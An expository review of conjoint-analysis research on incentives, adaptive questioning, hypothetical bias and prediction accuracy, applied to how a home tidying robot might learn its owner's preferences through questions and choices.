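*Incentive-aligned conjoint analysis* (Ding, Grewal and Liechty, 2005) reports an experiment conducted in a Chinese restaurant at dinnertime. The researchers compared conventional hypothetical conjoint surveys about dinner specials with versions in which participants' choices had real consequences. The choices with consequences were clearly better at predicting further choices that the researchers had left out of the estimation. A second experiment, with snacks, gave the same result.

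These experiments did not show whether better hypothetical questions would work equally well. Four later experiments in Germany tested this by comparing incentives with Sawtooth's three-stage adaptive survey. The researchers added an optional fourth stage, in which people rate how likely they are to buy certain products.

The most complete of the four experiments used food processors. Participants had a 1-in-30 chance of winning a processor plus whatever was left of €400 after paying for it. Some took a conventional static survey of 14 choice tasks, and others took the adaptive one. For each type of survey, the answers could determine the prize in only half the groups. Everyone then chose from the same sets of ten, six and six processors, with the option of buying nothing in the last set. These later choices could have real consequences in all groups.

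The hit rate in the table is the share of these further choices in which people picked the option the survey predicted they would like best. Random guessing would be right about 14% of the time. The reservation price is the most a person would pay for a product before preferring to buy nothing. The table shows typical reservation prices, averaged over all possible processors.

| Survey | Hit rate | Average predicted probability of the option chosen | Reservation price |
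|---|---|---|---|
| Static, hypothetical | 22.5% | 21.7% | €370 |
| Static, with incentives | 32.4% | 26.5% | €357 |
| Adaptive, hypothetical | 37.6% | 32.8% | €193 |
| Adaptive, with incentives | 45.7% | 40.8% | €169 |

Incentives and adaptive questions both improved predictions, and neither made the other less useful. The hypothetical adaptive survey predicted about as well as the static one with incentives, and the difference was not statistically significant.

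The other three experiments support this. In one, 278 people, mostly students, chose pizza menus, and each received a voucher for a menu they had picked and the change from €15. Each person later chose a menu from a set of 16. The static survey with incentives assigned the chosen menu an average probability of 17%, compared with 25% for the hypothetical adaptive survey and 35% for the adaptive survey with incentives. An experiment in which 242 people chose PlayStation bundles had similar results. The fourth experiment used the RankOrder mechanism with 209 people choosing fitness trackers, and compared only the two adaptive surveys. Incentives raised the hit rate from 36% to 45%, although each participant had only a 1% chance of winning.

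Incentives and adaptive questions seem to work in different ways. With incentives, people spent about 5% longer on each task, but their choices did not become significantly more consistent. Adaptive questions raised the scale of the part-worths by about 50%, and in the food-processor experiment people enjoyed the adaptive surveys more. A robot therefore still needs to choose its questions well, even when the answers have real consequences.

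The German results also bear on Li and colleagues' suggestion that changing the question format might prevent people from adapting to a survey. In the static surveys, predictions mostly stopped improving after a certain number of tasks, as Li and colleagues had found. In the longer adaptive surveys, predictions were usually best when the researchers used all the stages. This supports the suggestion, but each stage also collected a different kind of information, which alone might explain the improvement.

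Incentives helped less with predicting rankings. When participants in the food-processor experiment ranked six products, adaptive questions improved the match between predicted and actual rankings, but incentives had no detectable effect. Rankings matter for a robot because its owner's favourite run will sometimes be ruled out. If the owner is asleep next door, for instance, the robot has to choose among the quiet runs.

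The reservation prices in the table show that answers with consequences aren't necessarily accurate. Both surveys with incentives measured real willingness to pay, but the static one gave €357 and the adaptive one €169. Incentives lowered the figure by only 4% in the static survey and 12% in the adaptive one, while switching from static to adaptive questions roughly halved it. The static figures also rely on extrapolation, because they are above €350.95, the highest price shown in that survey. The adaptive survey with incentives gave the lowest reservation prices and made the best predictions, which is some reason to trust it more.

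Schramm (2025), *Incentive alignment in conjoint analysis*, combines 134 effect sizes from 34 articles, with 12,980 participants in total. Incentives raised the hit rate by 12%, but neither the abstract nor the announcement from Schramm's university, OVGU's *A new meta-analysis published in Marketing Letters*, specifies whether this is a relative increase or 12 percentage points. Starting from the 22.5% in the food-processor experiment, a relative increase would give 25%, which would hardly justify the expense, while an increase of 12 points would give 34.5%. In the German experiments with food processors and fitness trackers, incentives added 8 to 10 points, a relative increase of 22% to 44%. These results fit 12 points better than a relative 12%, but they are too few to settle the question.

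Giving choices real consequences helped more for durable goods and services than for everyday products, and the benefit grew with the chance of receiving the product. Indirect mechanisms such as RankOrder did not reduce the benefit, which is encouraging for robots that plan their own runs. Incentives help more in adaptive surveys than in static ones, according to OVGU, but in the food-processor experiment they helped both about equally.

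### Predicting that people want nothing

Hypothetical surveys can correctly identify a person's favourite option but be wrong about whether she wants any of the options. In another German experiment, 448 people repeatedly picked the video games they were most and least likely to buy, and also indicated which ones they would consider buying. When the answers could determine a prize, the odds of predicting a later choice correctly were about 2.4 times as high as when the answers were hypothetical. The hypothetical surveys more often predicted that someone would buy a game when she bought none. The opposite error, predicting no purchase when she bought a game, was about equally common in both kinds of survey.

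If the tidying robot asks the owner only which of two runs she prefers, it will always conclude that she wants one of them. It should therefore also offer "don't tidy today", the equivalent of buying nothing. She may choose that option less often when the question is hypothetical than when the robot is waiting at the door to act on her answer.

### How likely the consequences need to be

In most surveys with incentives, any one choice is still unlikely to have real consequences. Three eye-tracking experiments varied this probability from zero, as in a hypothetical survey, to one, as in a shop. As the probability increased, people examined the relevant information more carefully and completely. They also became more sensitive to price and less attracted to novelty.

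If this carries over to robots, hypothetical questions would exaggerate the appeal of unusual behaviour. An owner might like the idea of a robot that sorts her papers by colour, but dislike the result when she has to find something in them. A lottery with a small chance of a real outcome would correct only part of this error, because people in the experiments chose differently again when the outcome was certain.

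In the same experiments, people paid more attention to the rest of a questionnaire when a choice with a high chance of being real came at the beginning than when it came at the end, and their estimated preferences changed too. To get more from a few real choices, a robot with ten questions could begin with one about this evening's run, act on the answer, and then ask the others. It is unclear how long the effect would last if the remaining questions came days later.

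### Warnings, and comparisons that survive the bias

When real consequences are impossible, researchers can use a "cheap talk" script to warn people, before the questions begin, that respondents tend to overstate what they would pay in such surveys. They then ask people to answer as they would if the money were real. Researchers can also ask people afterwards how sure they are of their answers, and discount the unsure ones. In the 87 valuation studies with the larger overall bias, both methods significantly reduced it, and such remedies worked better for private goods than for public ones.

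The robot could easily use such a script, for example by saying, "People often tell me they don't mind noise and then switch me off." But the script pushes answers in one direction, and the right amount of pushing depends on how biased the robot's owner is. If she would have answered accurately without the warning, hearing it could make her overstate her dislike of noise. Reducing the average bias helps a company estimate total demand, but it could make a robot's estimate for one person worse.

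Another defence of hypothetical surveys is that their comparisons may be right even when the levels are wrong. Suppose a manufacturer wants to know whether hearing the robot makes people value quiet more. One group hears it and another only reads a description. If the true averages are 36 and 30 extra minutes for a quiet run, and both groups overstate by 21%, the manufacturer will observe about 44 and 36. The first group's figure is still 20% higher than the second's, so the proportional effect is correct, but the difference is about 7 minutes instead of 6.

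This works only if the bias is the same on both sides of the comparison. Schmidt and Bijmolt found that it varies with the type of good. With indirect methods, the predicted overstatement is 40% for specialty goods and 19% for convenience goods, so a survey would make a specialty good look about 18% more valuable, relative to a convenience good, than it really is. The eye-tracking results suggest that the bias also differs between attributes, since people gave more weight to price and less to novelty when choices became real. The robot has to compare attributes with each other, so these differences could distort its comparisons.

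The hit rates are further evidence that the bias does more than raise the utility of every product equally. In the fitness-tracker experiment, where people had to choose one product, the survey with incentives predicted their choices better than the hypothetical survey. An equal increase would have left each person's predicted favourite unchanged, so the incentives must have changed the relative part-worths, made the answers less noisy, or both.

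### Realistic pictures and overconfident estimates

A survey can also differ from real life in how it presents the options. Hauser and colleagues studied this with smartwatches that varied in colour, shape, strap and price. Some respondents read descriptions with simple images, while others saw realistic pictures and could switch between several views of each watch. Within each group, some had a 1-in-500 chance of receiving a watch or cash worth $500 in total, based on their answers. The others had the same chance of winning cash that did not depend on their answers. Three weeks later, respondents could choose one of twelve watches or none. The sample of 1,044 people excluded anyone who did not return for this choice.

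The hit rate for the later choice was 24% for people who had seen text and had no incentives, and 39% for people who had both realistic pictures and incentives. Guessing would achieve 7.7%. Other researchers later reanalyzed the data and found that pictures and incentives each improved predictions, but using both was no better than using one. In the German experiments, the benefits of adaptive questions and incentives did add up, so a remedy's value can depend on which others are already in use.

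The experiment also compared scale in the survey with scale in the later choice. The figures below are relative to the text survey without incentives.

| Presentation | Scale in the survey | Scale in the later choice |
|---|---|---|
| Text, no incentives | 1.00 | 0.35 |
| Realistic pictures and incentives | 0.86 | 0.61 |

People answered the text survey more consistently, but its part-worths were much too large for predicting what they chose three weeks later. Hauser and colleagues suggest that text makes it easier to answer consistently without making the answers more realistic. The later choice was also harder, with thirteen options instead of four, and people may have changed their minds in three weeks. Those differences could explain part of the fall in scale, but not why the fall was so much smaller with pictures and incentives.

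A robot that starts with a written questionnaire could make the same mistake. Suppose the answers imply a utility difference of 0.8 between two runs, which gives the better one a 69% chance of being chosen. If scale fell as much as it did after the text survey, the owner would choose that run only 57% of the time at home, or 64% with the smaller fall that followed pictures and incentives. A robot that kept using the questionnaire's scale would overestimate how much her later choices reveal about her preferences. Ghosal and colleagues' simulations showed that overestimating a person's reliability does more harm than underestimating it. The robot should therefore estimate scale again from choices made at home, or at least assume a lower value there.

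### Videos and live robots

People can watch a robot's behaviour in a video or in person. All the experiments above used products, and evidence is mixed on how closely a product's image can replace the product. Hauser and colleagues cite research in which pictures and animations gave nearly the same results as physical prototypes, but they also cite work by Dzyabura and others in which physical prototypes led to different part-worths. In Schmidt and Bijmolt's meta-analysis, letting people try a product before they stated a price had no significant effect on hypothetical bias.

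A video probably conveys some attributes better than others. It can show which papers the robot moves and where it puts them. Noise and running time are harder to convey, because the owner controls the volume of her phone and a 40-minute run becomes a short clip or a number on the screen. Someone who is relaxed watching a video of a robot arm passing close to a person may feel differently when the arm passes close to her.

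Whether a choice has consequences doesn't depend on whether the owner sees videos or live demonstrations. She might choose between two video clips and have her robot do what she picked, or she might watch two live demonstrations in a showroom and leave without a robot. A direct test would need to vary the format and the consequences separately, as the smartwatch experiment did with pictures and incentives. If the result were the same for robots as for smartwatches, a video followed by a real run would work as well as a live demonstration followed by one, and would take much less of the owner's time.

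### Questions the robot can act on

Companies seldom use incentive alignment, partly because of the cost. For the German experiments, two market research firms quoted prices for surveys of 100 people. The adaptive survey with incentives was the most expensive overall but the cheapest per percentage point of accuracy above guessing, at €211 compared with €512 for the hypothetical static survey. Gambling and privacy laws can also be obstacles, and a firm can't give away a product that doesn't exist yet. A home robot avoids nearly all of these problems because it can act on a person's choices when it tidies the room, which it would do anyway.

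The owner still loses something when the robot asks her a question. To learn how she weighs quiet against speed, the robot has to let her choose between a quiet, slow run worth 2.8 to her and a loud, fast one worth 2.4. If it can also manage a quiet, fast run that leaves her papers alone, worth 3.4, she loses at least 0.6 that evening whichever she chooses. The robot could reduce the average loss to about 0.12 by carrying out her choice only one time in five and otherwise doing the best run it knows. But she might then think less about the question, as people did in the eye-tracking experiments when their choices were less likely to count.

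When her choice has a real consequence, her answer reflects what she actually wants this evening, but this evening may not be typical. If she is going out, she has no reason to avoid noise and may pick the loud run. The robot would wrongly conclude that she doesn't mind noise unless it also recorded whether she was at home.

She may also answer in order to teach the robot. In the Direct mechanism, an answer affects only one outcome, but a learning robot also uses it for every later run. Suppose she would accept having a few unimportant papers moved tonight in return for a quick run. She might still choose the slow run because she fears the robot will conclude that it may always move her papers. That would be a sensible way to influence the robot, but it would misrepresent what she wanted tonight. The robot could give her less reason to do this by letting her mark an answer as applying only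 to today.

### Actions the robot cannot try out

The Direct mechanism is unsuitable for actions that are dangerous, expensive or impossible to undo. For example, a robot can't offer its owner the choice of having a letter shredded, and occasionally shred one, to find out whether she minds. Market researchers have the same difficulty with cars, which are too expensive to give away, and with prescription drugs, which they can't legally hand out.

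For some of these actions, the robot could try a milder version, such as moving old letters to a tray marked for shredding and seeing whether she takes any back. Her choices about the tray would have real consequences, but they would mostly reveal how she feels about having letters moved. The robot would still have to extrapolate to how she would feel about losing them permanently.

A question about a rare event doesn't have to be hypothetical. If the robot asks what to do when it finds a window open in the rain, and will follow the answer, the answer has a small chance of mattering. In the German experiment with fitness trackers, a 1% chance of a prize was enough to improve predictions. Schramm's finding that incentives work better when the payout is more likely suggests that answers about rare events will still be less reliable than answers about tonight's run.

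The robot can compensate by asking her again when the event occurs and her answer is certain to count. Since the event is rare, this would seldom interrupt her. She could also see the actual letter, which she could not do when she gave permission months earlier. Asking again won't work in emergencies, such as when a candle sets fire to the papers on her desk while she is out and the robot has to decide at once whether to spray them with water. The robot then has only her hypothetical answer and whatever it can infer from her other choices.

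## How well survey choices predict behaviour outside the survey

In the experiments with pizza menus and food processors, people made their later choices inside the study, from sets the researchers had chosen. A robot's owner will choose at home, with other things on her mind. Some researchers have tested predictions in conditions closer to everyday life by surveying people, waiting, and then checking what the same people did.

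### A music service, five months after launch

In *Predicting New Service Adoption with Conjoint Analysis*, Wlömert and Eggers (2016) surveyed 2,679 music consumers before a new streaming service launched. Five months after the launch, they contacted the same people and compared the predictions from the survey with who had adopted the service.

The study compared four kinds of survey: standard choice-based conjoint, conjoint with incentives added through a Becker-DeGroot-Marschak lottery, dual response, and a combination of the lottery and dual response. In each dual-response task, respondents first picked the option they liked best and then said whether they would buy it.

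Incentives and dual response each made predictions more accurate than the standard survey. Using both did not improve accuracy further, but it gave the most realistic estimates of willingness to pay. *Choice-Based Conjoint Analysis*, a handbook chapter that Eggers co-wrote, explains that the separate question in dual response makes the option of buying nothing more noticeable, which leads to more realistic forecasts of how many people will adopt a product. The separate question also stops people from picking "none" to avoid a difficult comparison.

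A robot could easily use dual response by asking the owner which of two runs she prefers, and then whether she wants it to tidy at all. Because the second question helped even without incentives, it might be useful for actions the robot can't try out, such as shredding letters.

### Predicting who will accept and who will decline

Health researchers can often check survey predictions against medical records or what happens in a clinic or pharmacy. They report sensitivity and specificity, two measures borrowed from diagnostic testing. Sensitivity is the percentage of correct predictions among people who accepted a service, and specificity is the percentage of correct predictions among people who declined it.

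*How well do discrete choice experiments predict health choices?* (2018), a meta-analysis by Matthew Quaife and colleagues, pooled six studies and found a sensitivity of 88% and a specificity of 34%. *Prediction accuracy of discrete choice experiments in health-related research* (2025), by Zhang, Ho and colleagues, searched for studies up to July 2024, pooled ten, and found a sensitivity of 89% (95% confidence interval 77% to 95%) and a specificity of 52% (32% to 72%).

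The table applies these figures to 100 people, of whom 50 accept a service and 50 decline it.

| Meta-analysis | Accept, as predicted | Accept, despite predicted refusal | Decline, as predicted | Decline, despite predicted acceptance | Total predicted to accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quaife and colleagues | 44 | 6 | 17 | 33 | 77 |
| Zhang and colleagues | 45 | 5 | 26 | 24 | 69 |

If 50 out of 100 people accept a service, the earlier figures give 77 predicted acceptances, and 33 of those 77 people decline. The later figures are better, but about a third of the people predicted to accept still decline. The problem is worse for unpopular services. If only 20 out of 100 people accept, the later figures give 56 predicted acceptances, and 38 of those people decline. With the later figures, the forecast is too high unless more than about 81% of people accept.

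High sensitivity alone does not show that a survey predicts behaviour well, because predicting that everyone will accept gives a sensitivity of 100%. In a Dutch study of bowel cancer screening, the survey predicted that 555 of 568 people would take part, and 520 did. The predictions were right for 90% of people, but predicting that everyone would take part would have been right for 92%. The survey correctly predicted only 3 of the 48 refusals.

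Zhang and colleagues list the counts for twelve data sets, which allows the same comparison for each. In six of them, the survey's predictions were less accurate than assuming that everyone would do what the majority did. This comparison slightly disadvantages the surveys, because a researcher may not know in advance what the majority will do. However, a robot's manufacturer could find out from existing owners.

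The rise in specificity from 34% to 52% also depends heavily on three studies by one research team. Without them, the later figure falls to 39%. Some of that team's models let scale vary and gave people different part-worths for opting out. These features may explain the better predictions, but Zhang and colleagues warn that something else about the team's work could be responsible. It is still worth trying to have a robot estimate how readily its owner says "don't tidy today" separately from how she compares one tidying run with another.

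For a home robot, specificity will often matter more than sensitivity. If the robot wrongly predicts that the owner will refuse, her study stays untidy for an evening, which is usually less serious than moving her papers when she doesn't want it to. The robot could make unwanted tidying less frequent by acting only when it puts the probability of acceptance above, say, 90% instead of 50%, but it would then miss more evenings when she would have been happy for it to tidy.

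### When the share is right and the individuals are wrong

Mistakes in opposite directions cancel in a market share but add up in the individual error rate:

error in the share = (wrongly predicted to accept − wrongly predicted to decline) / everyone

individual error rate = (wrongly predicted to accept + wrongly predicted to decline) / everyone

The same arithmetic applies to a choice between two kinds of run. Suppose that 60 of 100 owners want quiet runs and 40 want fast ones, and that a survey produces these predictions:

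| | Wants quiet | Wants fast | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted to want quiet | 40 | 20 | 60 |
| Predicted to want fast | 20 | 20 | 40 |

The forecast of 60 to 40 is exactly right, but 40 owners get the wrong kind of run. If the manufacturer had set every robot to quiet without surveying anyone, it would also have been wrong for 40 owners.

Real data can look much like this. The table below, calculated from the counts that Zhang and colleagues collected, gives both levels for six of the twelve data sets.

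| Decision | People | Predicted to accept | Accepted | Individual predictions that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flu vaccination, Netherlands (published 2019) | 418 | 61% | 63% | 6% |
| Flu vaccination, Netherlands (published 2020) | 377 | 69% | 65% | 13% |
| Hepatitis B vaccination for newborns, Netherlands | 247 | 91% | 84% | 20% |
| Breathing machine for sleep apnoea, France | 138 | 49% | 41% | 36% |
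| Pharmacist's advice on drinking, Thailand | 162 | 33% | 27% | 45% |
| Heart screening in a pharmacy, Scotland | 133 | 82% | 29% | 57% |

In the first five rows, the predicted share is within eight percentage points of the actual share, but the individual error rate ranges from 6% to 45%. The Thai study by Muadthong and Kessomboon is the most extreme case. Its survey predicted that 54 people would accept the advice, and 43 did, but only 12 of those 43 were among the 54. Picking 54 people at random would have found about 14 of the 43.

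The flu studies show that individual predictions can also be very accurate. Zhang and colleagues suggest that decisions about prevention may be simpler than decisions about treating a disease. People also decide whether to get a flu vaccine every year, so many respondents may have been describing a habit. If habit explains the accuracy, we should expect to predict an owner's choices better for chores she has often handed over to a robot than for chores she has never seen one do.

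Predicted shares can also be badly wrong when most of the errors go in the same direction. A model predicted that 58.5% of Dutch breast cancer patients would choose to have surgery at a hospital known for its superior care. Only 21.7% did, and most of the others went to nearby hospitals.

The best statistical model can also depend on whether the aim is to predict market shares or individual preferences. Krieger, Green and Umesh (1998) suggest that pooled models will often predict market shares well when more of an attribute is always better or always worse, as more noise is always worse. Otherwise, individual part-worths predict preferences better. This probably applies to how often a robot tidies, since some owners would like it done daily and others would find that a nuisance.

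*The Cost of Simplifying Preference Models* reports that simple models often predict an individual's preferences better than complex ones, even when the complex model is the true one. The extra parameters are so uncertain that they add more error than they remove. For market shares, however, the true model is much more likely to predict better. A plausible reason is that random errors in the extra parameters differ from person to person and cancel in the total, while an oversimplified model can err in the same direction for many people. A robot's designer should therefore be wary of choosing a complex model just because it forecasts market shares well.

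### Where people overstate and where they understate

*Hypothetical bias in stated choice experiments* (Haghani, Bliemer and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 57 studies from four fields that compared hypothetical choices with more realistic ones. The table counts these studies by result. "Mixed" means a study found bias on one measure but not another.

| Field | Significant bias | Mixed | No significant bias |
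|---|---|---|---|
| Transport | 11 | 1 | 2 |
| Consumer goods | 11 | 4 | 3 |
| Environment | 7 | 2 | 6 |
| Health | 2 | 1 | 7 |

Haghani and colleagues speculate that health surveys do well because patients and doctors take questions about health more seriously than shoppers take questions about pasta. But the fields also used different tests, with health researchers mostly looking at real decisions and environmental and consumer researchers mostly using laboratory choices that might cost participants money. The second part of the review adds studies from psychology and neuroscience and sorts the comparisons by realism. Only 7 used everyday choices that the researchers did not influence, while 39 used experiments with some real consequences.

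Survey choices can also predict poorly who will decline, even when a study finds no significant bias. In two of the seven health studies in the last column, one on a lifestyle programme for people with diabetes and the other on preventive treatment for tuberculosis, they correctly predicted 31% and 43% of the people who declined (the specificity).

The direction of the bias differs between fields. People usually overstate what they would pay for goods, but most transport studies found that they understate what they would pay to save time. Brownstone and Small compared drivers' survey answers with their behaviour on real toll roads, and the survey value of time was less than half the value implied by behaviour. In a laboratory experiment by Krčál and colleagues, the only difference between the two conditions was whether participants really had to wait. The hypothetical value of time was 70%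 of the real one, and people took much less account of their other commitments when the waiting was imaginary. One exception is a study of Sydney commuters in which the survey gave too high a value for time on public transport.

One explanation is the hot-cold empathy gap, in which people in a calm state underestimate how strongly they will feel when they are stuck in traffic or late for an appointment. Kang and Camerer found a bias in the same direction, with people paying more to avoid eating something unpleasant when the threat was real than when it was hypothetical.

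This matters for the tidying robot because its owner mostly has to weigh inconveniences rather than expenses. With her true part-worths, she would accept about 33 extra minutes for a quiet run. If she undervalues time as much as Krčál's participants did, she will seem willing to accept 48. But she may also underestimate how much noise will bother her. If she understates both by the same proportion, the errors cancel and the estimate of 33 minutes is right.

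Overstating the benefit of a tidy study and understating the nuisance of getting one both make tidying look more attractive than it will be, so the errors add up when she decides whether she wants the robot to tidy at all. The robot would then tidy on evenings when she would rather it didn't.

People can also overstate a preference because it reflects well on them. Johansson-Stenman and Svedsäter found significant bias when people chose how much to give to a wildlife campaign, but not when they chose a voucher for themselves. An owner might likewise tell the robot she always wants the run that saves the most energy, then get annoyed at how slow that run is.

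There is some evidence that people judge trade-offs better than they judge whether to buy. In experiments with steak and salmon, hypothetical answers exaggerated how much people would pay for the product as a whole, but not how much extra they would pay for better quality. A robot could then rely more on its owner's comparison of quiet and speed than on her answer about whether she wants a run at all. But other studies of food found bias in the trade-offs, and Zhang and colleagues report that none of the 14 health studies they reviewed checked trade-offs against real decisions. *Reality Check* says that part-worths from surveys often show "marked inconsistencies" with those inferred from the market, and proposes estimating them from both kinds of data.

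### Whether part-worths last

Predictions can also fail because people change after the survey. Araña and León surveyed consumers about corporate social responsibility and compared the predicted market shares with real ones. The two were statistically similar in the first month, but the real shares then moved in ways the survey had not predicted. They attribute the gap more to people learning and adapting, which the survey could not capture, than to its questions being hypothetical. A robot's owner will also learn after the survey, for instance that the robot always puts her papers on the same shelf.

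Market shares can shift for many reasons, so testing directly whether tastes change means asking the same people the same questions again. In Clayton and colleagues' surveys, people's answers were about as consistent after a week (79.5%) as after a few moments (77%). The comparison is rough because the surveys differed, but it shows no sign that tastes changed much within a week.

Results from one week are little evidence of what happens over months. The streaming service follow-up gives only indirect evidence about longer periods, because it compared survey predictions with a single decision and did not measure part-worths again. Its more accurate surveys must have captured something that lasted at least five months, but a general liking for streaming would be enough to explain that. The part-worths of individual features could have changed considerably over the same period.

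A robot could measure such changes itself by repeating some questions within minutes and others after several months. Suppose the owner gives the same answer 77% of the time within minutes but only 70% of the time after three months. If her true preference on a question has reversed with probability s, and her error rate is the same as before, then

0.70 = (1 − s) × 0.77 + s × 0.23

which gives s = 0.13. About one preference in eight has reversed, and the rest of the inconsistency is ordinary noise. The robot would need many repeated questions to estimate this precisely, since the difference between 77% and 70% could easily arise by chance in a few dozen answers.

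Asking people about their preferences can make those preferences look more stable. Haghani and colleagues describe experiments in which people rated some goods, chose between two they liked almost equally, and then rated them again. They rated the chosen item higher than before and the rejected one lower. Johansson-Stenman and Svedsäter found less hypothetical bias when the same people made both the hypothetical and the real choices than when different people made each, and suggested that people try to be consistent. Follow-ups with the same respondents may therefore somewhat overstate how well surveys predict behaviour, though the effect is probably weaker when months rather than minutes have passed.

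### From one decision to every evening

Most of the follow-ups checked a single decision, such as whether someone got vaccinated or adopted a music service. Zhang and colleagues compared one-off actions with treatments that required a longer commitment and found no significant difference in how well surveys predicted them (p = 0.59). But only four of the twelve data sets involved a longer commitment, and the studies did not follow patients over time, so they would have missed anyone who started a treatment and later stopped.

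Some transport studies come closer to daily life. Fifer and colleagues used GPS to track Sydney motorists in a field experiment that charged them for driving, and compared their behaviour with their own survey choices. They found significant bias at the individual level. Cheap talk scripts and questions about how certain people were of their choices could reduce it, but a follow-up analysis found that adjusting for certainty incorrectly could leave the results more biased than no adjustment. In a Danish road-pricing experiment, drivers changed their behaviour more than they had said they would.

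Even these drivers made their own decisions, while a robot's owner delegates hers. A patient's refusal of a vaccine appears in her medical record, but an owner who does not complain when the robot moves her papers may be content or may not have noticed yet. Other people in the home may also affect what she accepts. A childhood vaccination study discussed by Zhang and colleagues found that partners, relatives, friends and health professionals influenced mothers' decisions far more than the vaccine's attributes did. A survey of the owner alone could miss the influence of a partner who works in the home office on Thursdays.

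Sensitivity and specificity also measure how well a survey distinguishes between people, but a robot with one owner has to predict what that owner wants on a particular evening. Suppose the owner wants her study tidied on 25 evenings out of 30. Any of the health studies would count a survey as correct if it classified her as someone who accepts tidying, but a robot that relied on that survey would still tidy on the five evenings when she had spread out her papers for the next day's work. To test predictions of individual decisions, researchers would have to record many decisions by each owner, along with what was different about the evenings when the owner said no.

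## User studies of robots that learn from people's choices

The experiments below each had between 10 and 42 participants, usually for a single session. None followed a robot's owner over dozens of evenings. Most participants could watch a real or simulated robot carry out the behaviour they were judging, and some could watch it act on what they had taught it.

### Passengers who did not want a copy of their own driving

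A self-driving car could learn its owner's preferences by copying her driving. In *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?*, Basu, Yang and colleagues (2018) tested whether people would like the result. Fifteen students first drove a simulator through 14 traffic situations, such as changing lanes behind a slow car. In a later session, each student rode as a passenger in four simulated cars. One copied the student's own driving, one copied another participant's, one was aggressive and one was defensive. The students did not know that any car copied them, and the researchers changed the scenery and smoothed the steering to disguise the copying. The researchers compared driving styles using a defensiveness score, which combined features such as the distance to the car in front and the speed in turns.

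On average, the students preferred a more defensive style than their own, and nine of the 15 preferred a different style in at least one of the four situations they rode through. Yet in each situation, 80% to 93% preferred the style they believed was closest to their own. They were often mistaken, since 46% to 67% failed to identify their own driving. The style they thought was theirs had a correlation of 0.86 with the style they preferred, but only 0.40 with their actual style. One participant, riding in a copy of their own driving, complained that the car left more room than they would have.

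A car that copied these students would often have driven in a way they disliked. If it had asked whether they wanted it to drive as they do, most would probably have said yes while picturing a style that was not their own. Driving is revealed preference in the economists' sense, but it reveals what a person wants when she is the one driving. Basu and colleagues point to earlier research in which people preferred lower speeds when someone else was in control. The tidying robot could make the same mistake if it learned by watching its owner tidy. When she is in a hurry, she may sweep her papers into a pile because she will remember what is in it, but she may not want the robot to do the same.

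The evidence that the students preferred a more defensive driving style than their own is not strong. The difference was statistically significant in only two of the four situations. In another, the students on average chose a more aggressive style than their own, partly because several of them drove more defensively than the defensive car. The statistical test also treated about 60 choices by 15 people as independent observations, which makes the result look more certain than it is. And because the simulator did not move, nobody felt the car brake or corner.

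Later work suggests that the driving style people prefer depends on the person and the situation. In another simulator study, *Investigating Users’ Preferences in Adaptive Driving Styles for Level 2 Driving Automation*, Sajednia, Akash and colleagues name the traffic scenario and trust in the car among the factors that determine this preference. A Florida Atlantic University news release, *Do Passengers Want Self-driving Cars to Behave More or Less Like Them?*, describes a survey in which people who trusted the technology wanted a car that matched their own driving. This need not contradict Basu and colleagues, because a survey records how people think they drive, and the students in their simulator study also preferred the style they thought was theirs.

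### Teaching a robot arm with questions

Demonstrating a task is harder with a robot arm than with a car, so asking people questions adds more information. Bıyık and colleagues had 15 people teach a Fetch, a mobile robot with a seven-jointed arm, to move its hand to a target while avoiding a block and staying low over the table. The three features of each movement were its average distances from the target, the table and the block. Each person taught the robot once by steering the arm with a keyboard to give five demonstrations, and once by giving one demonstration and then answering 15 questions, each a choice between two movements. The researchers trained the robot on both resulting reward functions and had the real arm perform the task in new layouts.

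Participants judged that the robot did the task better after it had asked questions, and they preferred to teach it that way. They did not find teaching this way significantly easier, and several complained about the roughly 45-second wait for each question.

The new layouts showed that, after five demonstrations, the robot sometimes put far too much weight on avoiding the block. When the researchers moved the block closer to the arm, the robot did not try to reach the target, because under its weights the expected penalty for passing the block was larger than the reward for arriving. A conventional survey holdout task, which would have tested the same weights on choices between movements in the original layout, might have missed this error.

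However, the researchers had told all 15 people to teach the robot the same task, so one well-chosen reward function could have served them all. The experiment is evidence that questions help a robot learn a task, but it did not test whether the robot can learn one person's taste.

A second experiment came closer to that. It compared questions chosen by information gain with questions chosen by volume removal. Fifteen people answered questions about simulated driving and tossing tasks, and 12 answered questions about the real arm. Each person answered 30 questions per task, half of each kind. After the simulated tasks, participants watched the best behaviour according to the weights learned from each kind of question. They thought the behaviour based on information gain fitted their preferences significantly better.

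This final comparison is a useful addition to marketing's holdout tasks. A holdout task tests whether a model can predict a choice among options that the researcher picked. A robot picks its own behaviour, and if its weights contain an error, the behaviour that scores highest may do so because of the error. Showing people that behaviour tests the weights where they are most likely to fail. However, the experiment may have made both methods look better than they would in a home, because the researchers first asked people to rank the features in plain language, to encourage them to be consistent. An owner at home would not have had that preparation.

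### Questions that improve as the robot learns

Once the tidying robot has good estimates of its owner's part-worths, choosing questions by information gain means mostly asking her to compare runs she likes about equally, such as a loud, slow run that leaves her papers alone (worth 1.8) and a quiet, fast one that moves them (worth 1.6). The robot could already do a run worth 3.4, but including it in a question would yield little information. After seeing one mediocre pair after another, she may conclude that the robot has learned nothing.

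An older search method called CMA-ES (covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy) has the opposite problem. It shows people better and better behaviours, but they are often so similar that people struggle to rank them. Dennler, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Improving User Experience in Preference-Based Optimization of Reward Functions for Assistive Robots*, combined the two approaches in an algorithm called CMA-ES-IG, where IG stands for information gain. Dennler, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Improving through Interaction*, describe a slightly simplified version:

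1. Represent each behaviour as a point whose coordinates are its features, and start with a normal distribution over these points.
2. Draw many candidate behaviours from the distribution.
3. Sort the candidates into as many clusters as there are behaviours to show, and pick the centre of each cluster. The centres are well apart, so people can tell the behaviours apart and their ranking is informative.
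4. Ask the person to rank these behaviours.
5. Update the belief about her weights by Bayes' rule.
6. Move the distribution towards the behaviours she ranked highest, and stretch it in directions that seem to lead to better ones. Then return to step 2.

Step 5 requires the probability of a whole ranking, which the algorithm calculates by treating the ranking as a series of logit choices. Suppose the tidying robot's owner ranks three runs worth 2.8, 2.4 and 1.6 to her. The probability that she puts the best one first is 51%, and the probability that she then prefers the second to the third is 69%. She therefore gives the correct ranking 0.51 × 0.69 = 35% of the time, compared with 17% if she ranked at random.

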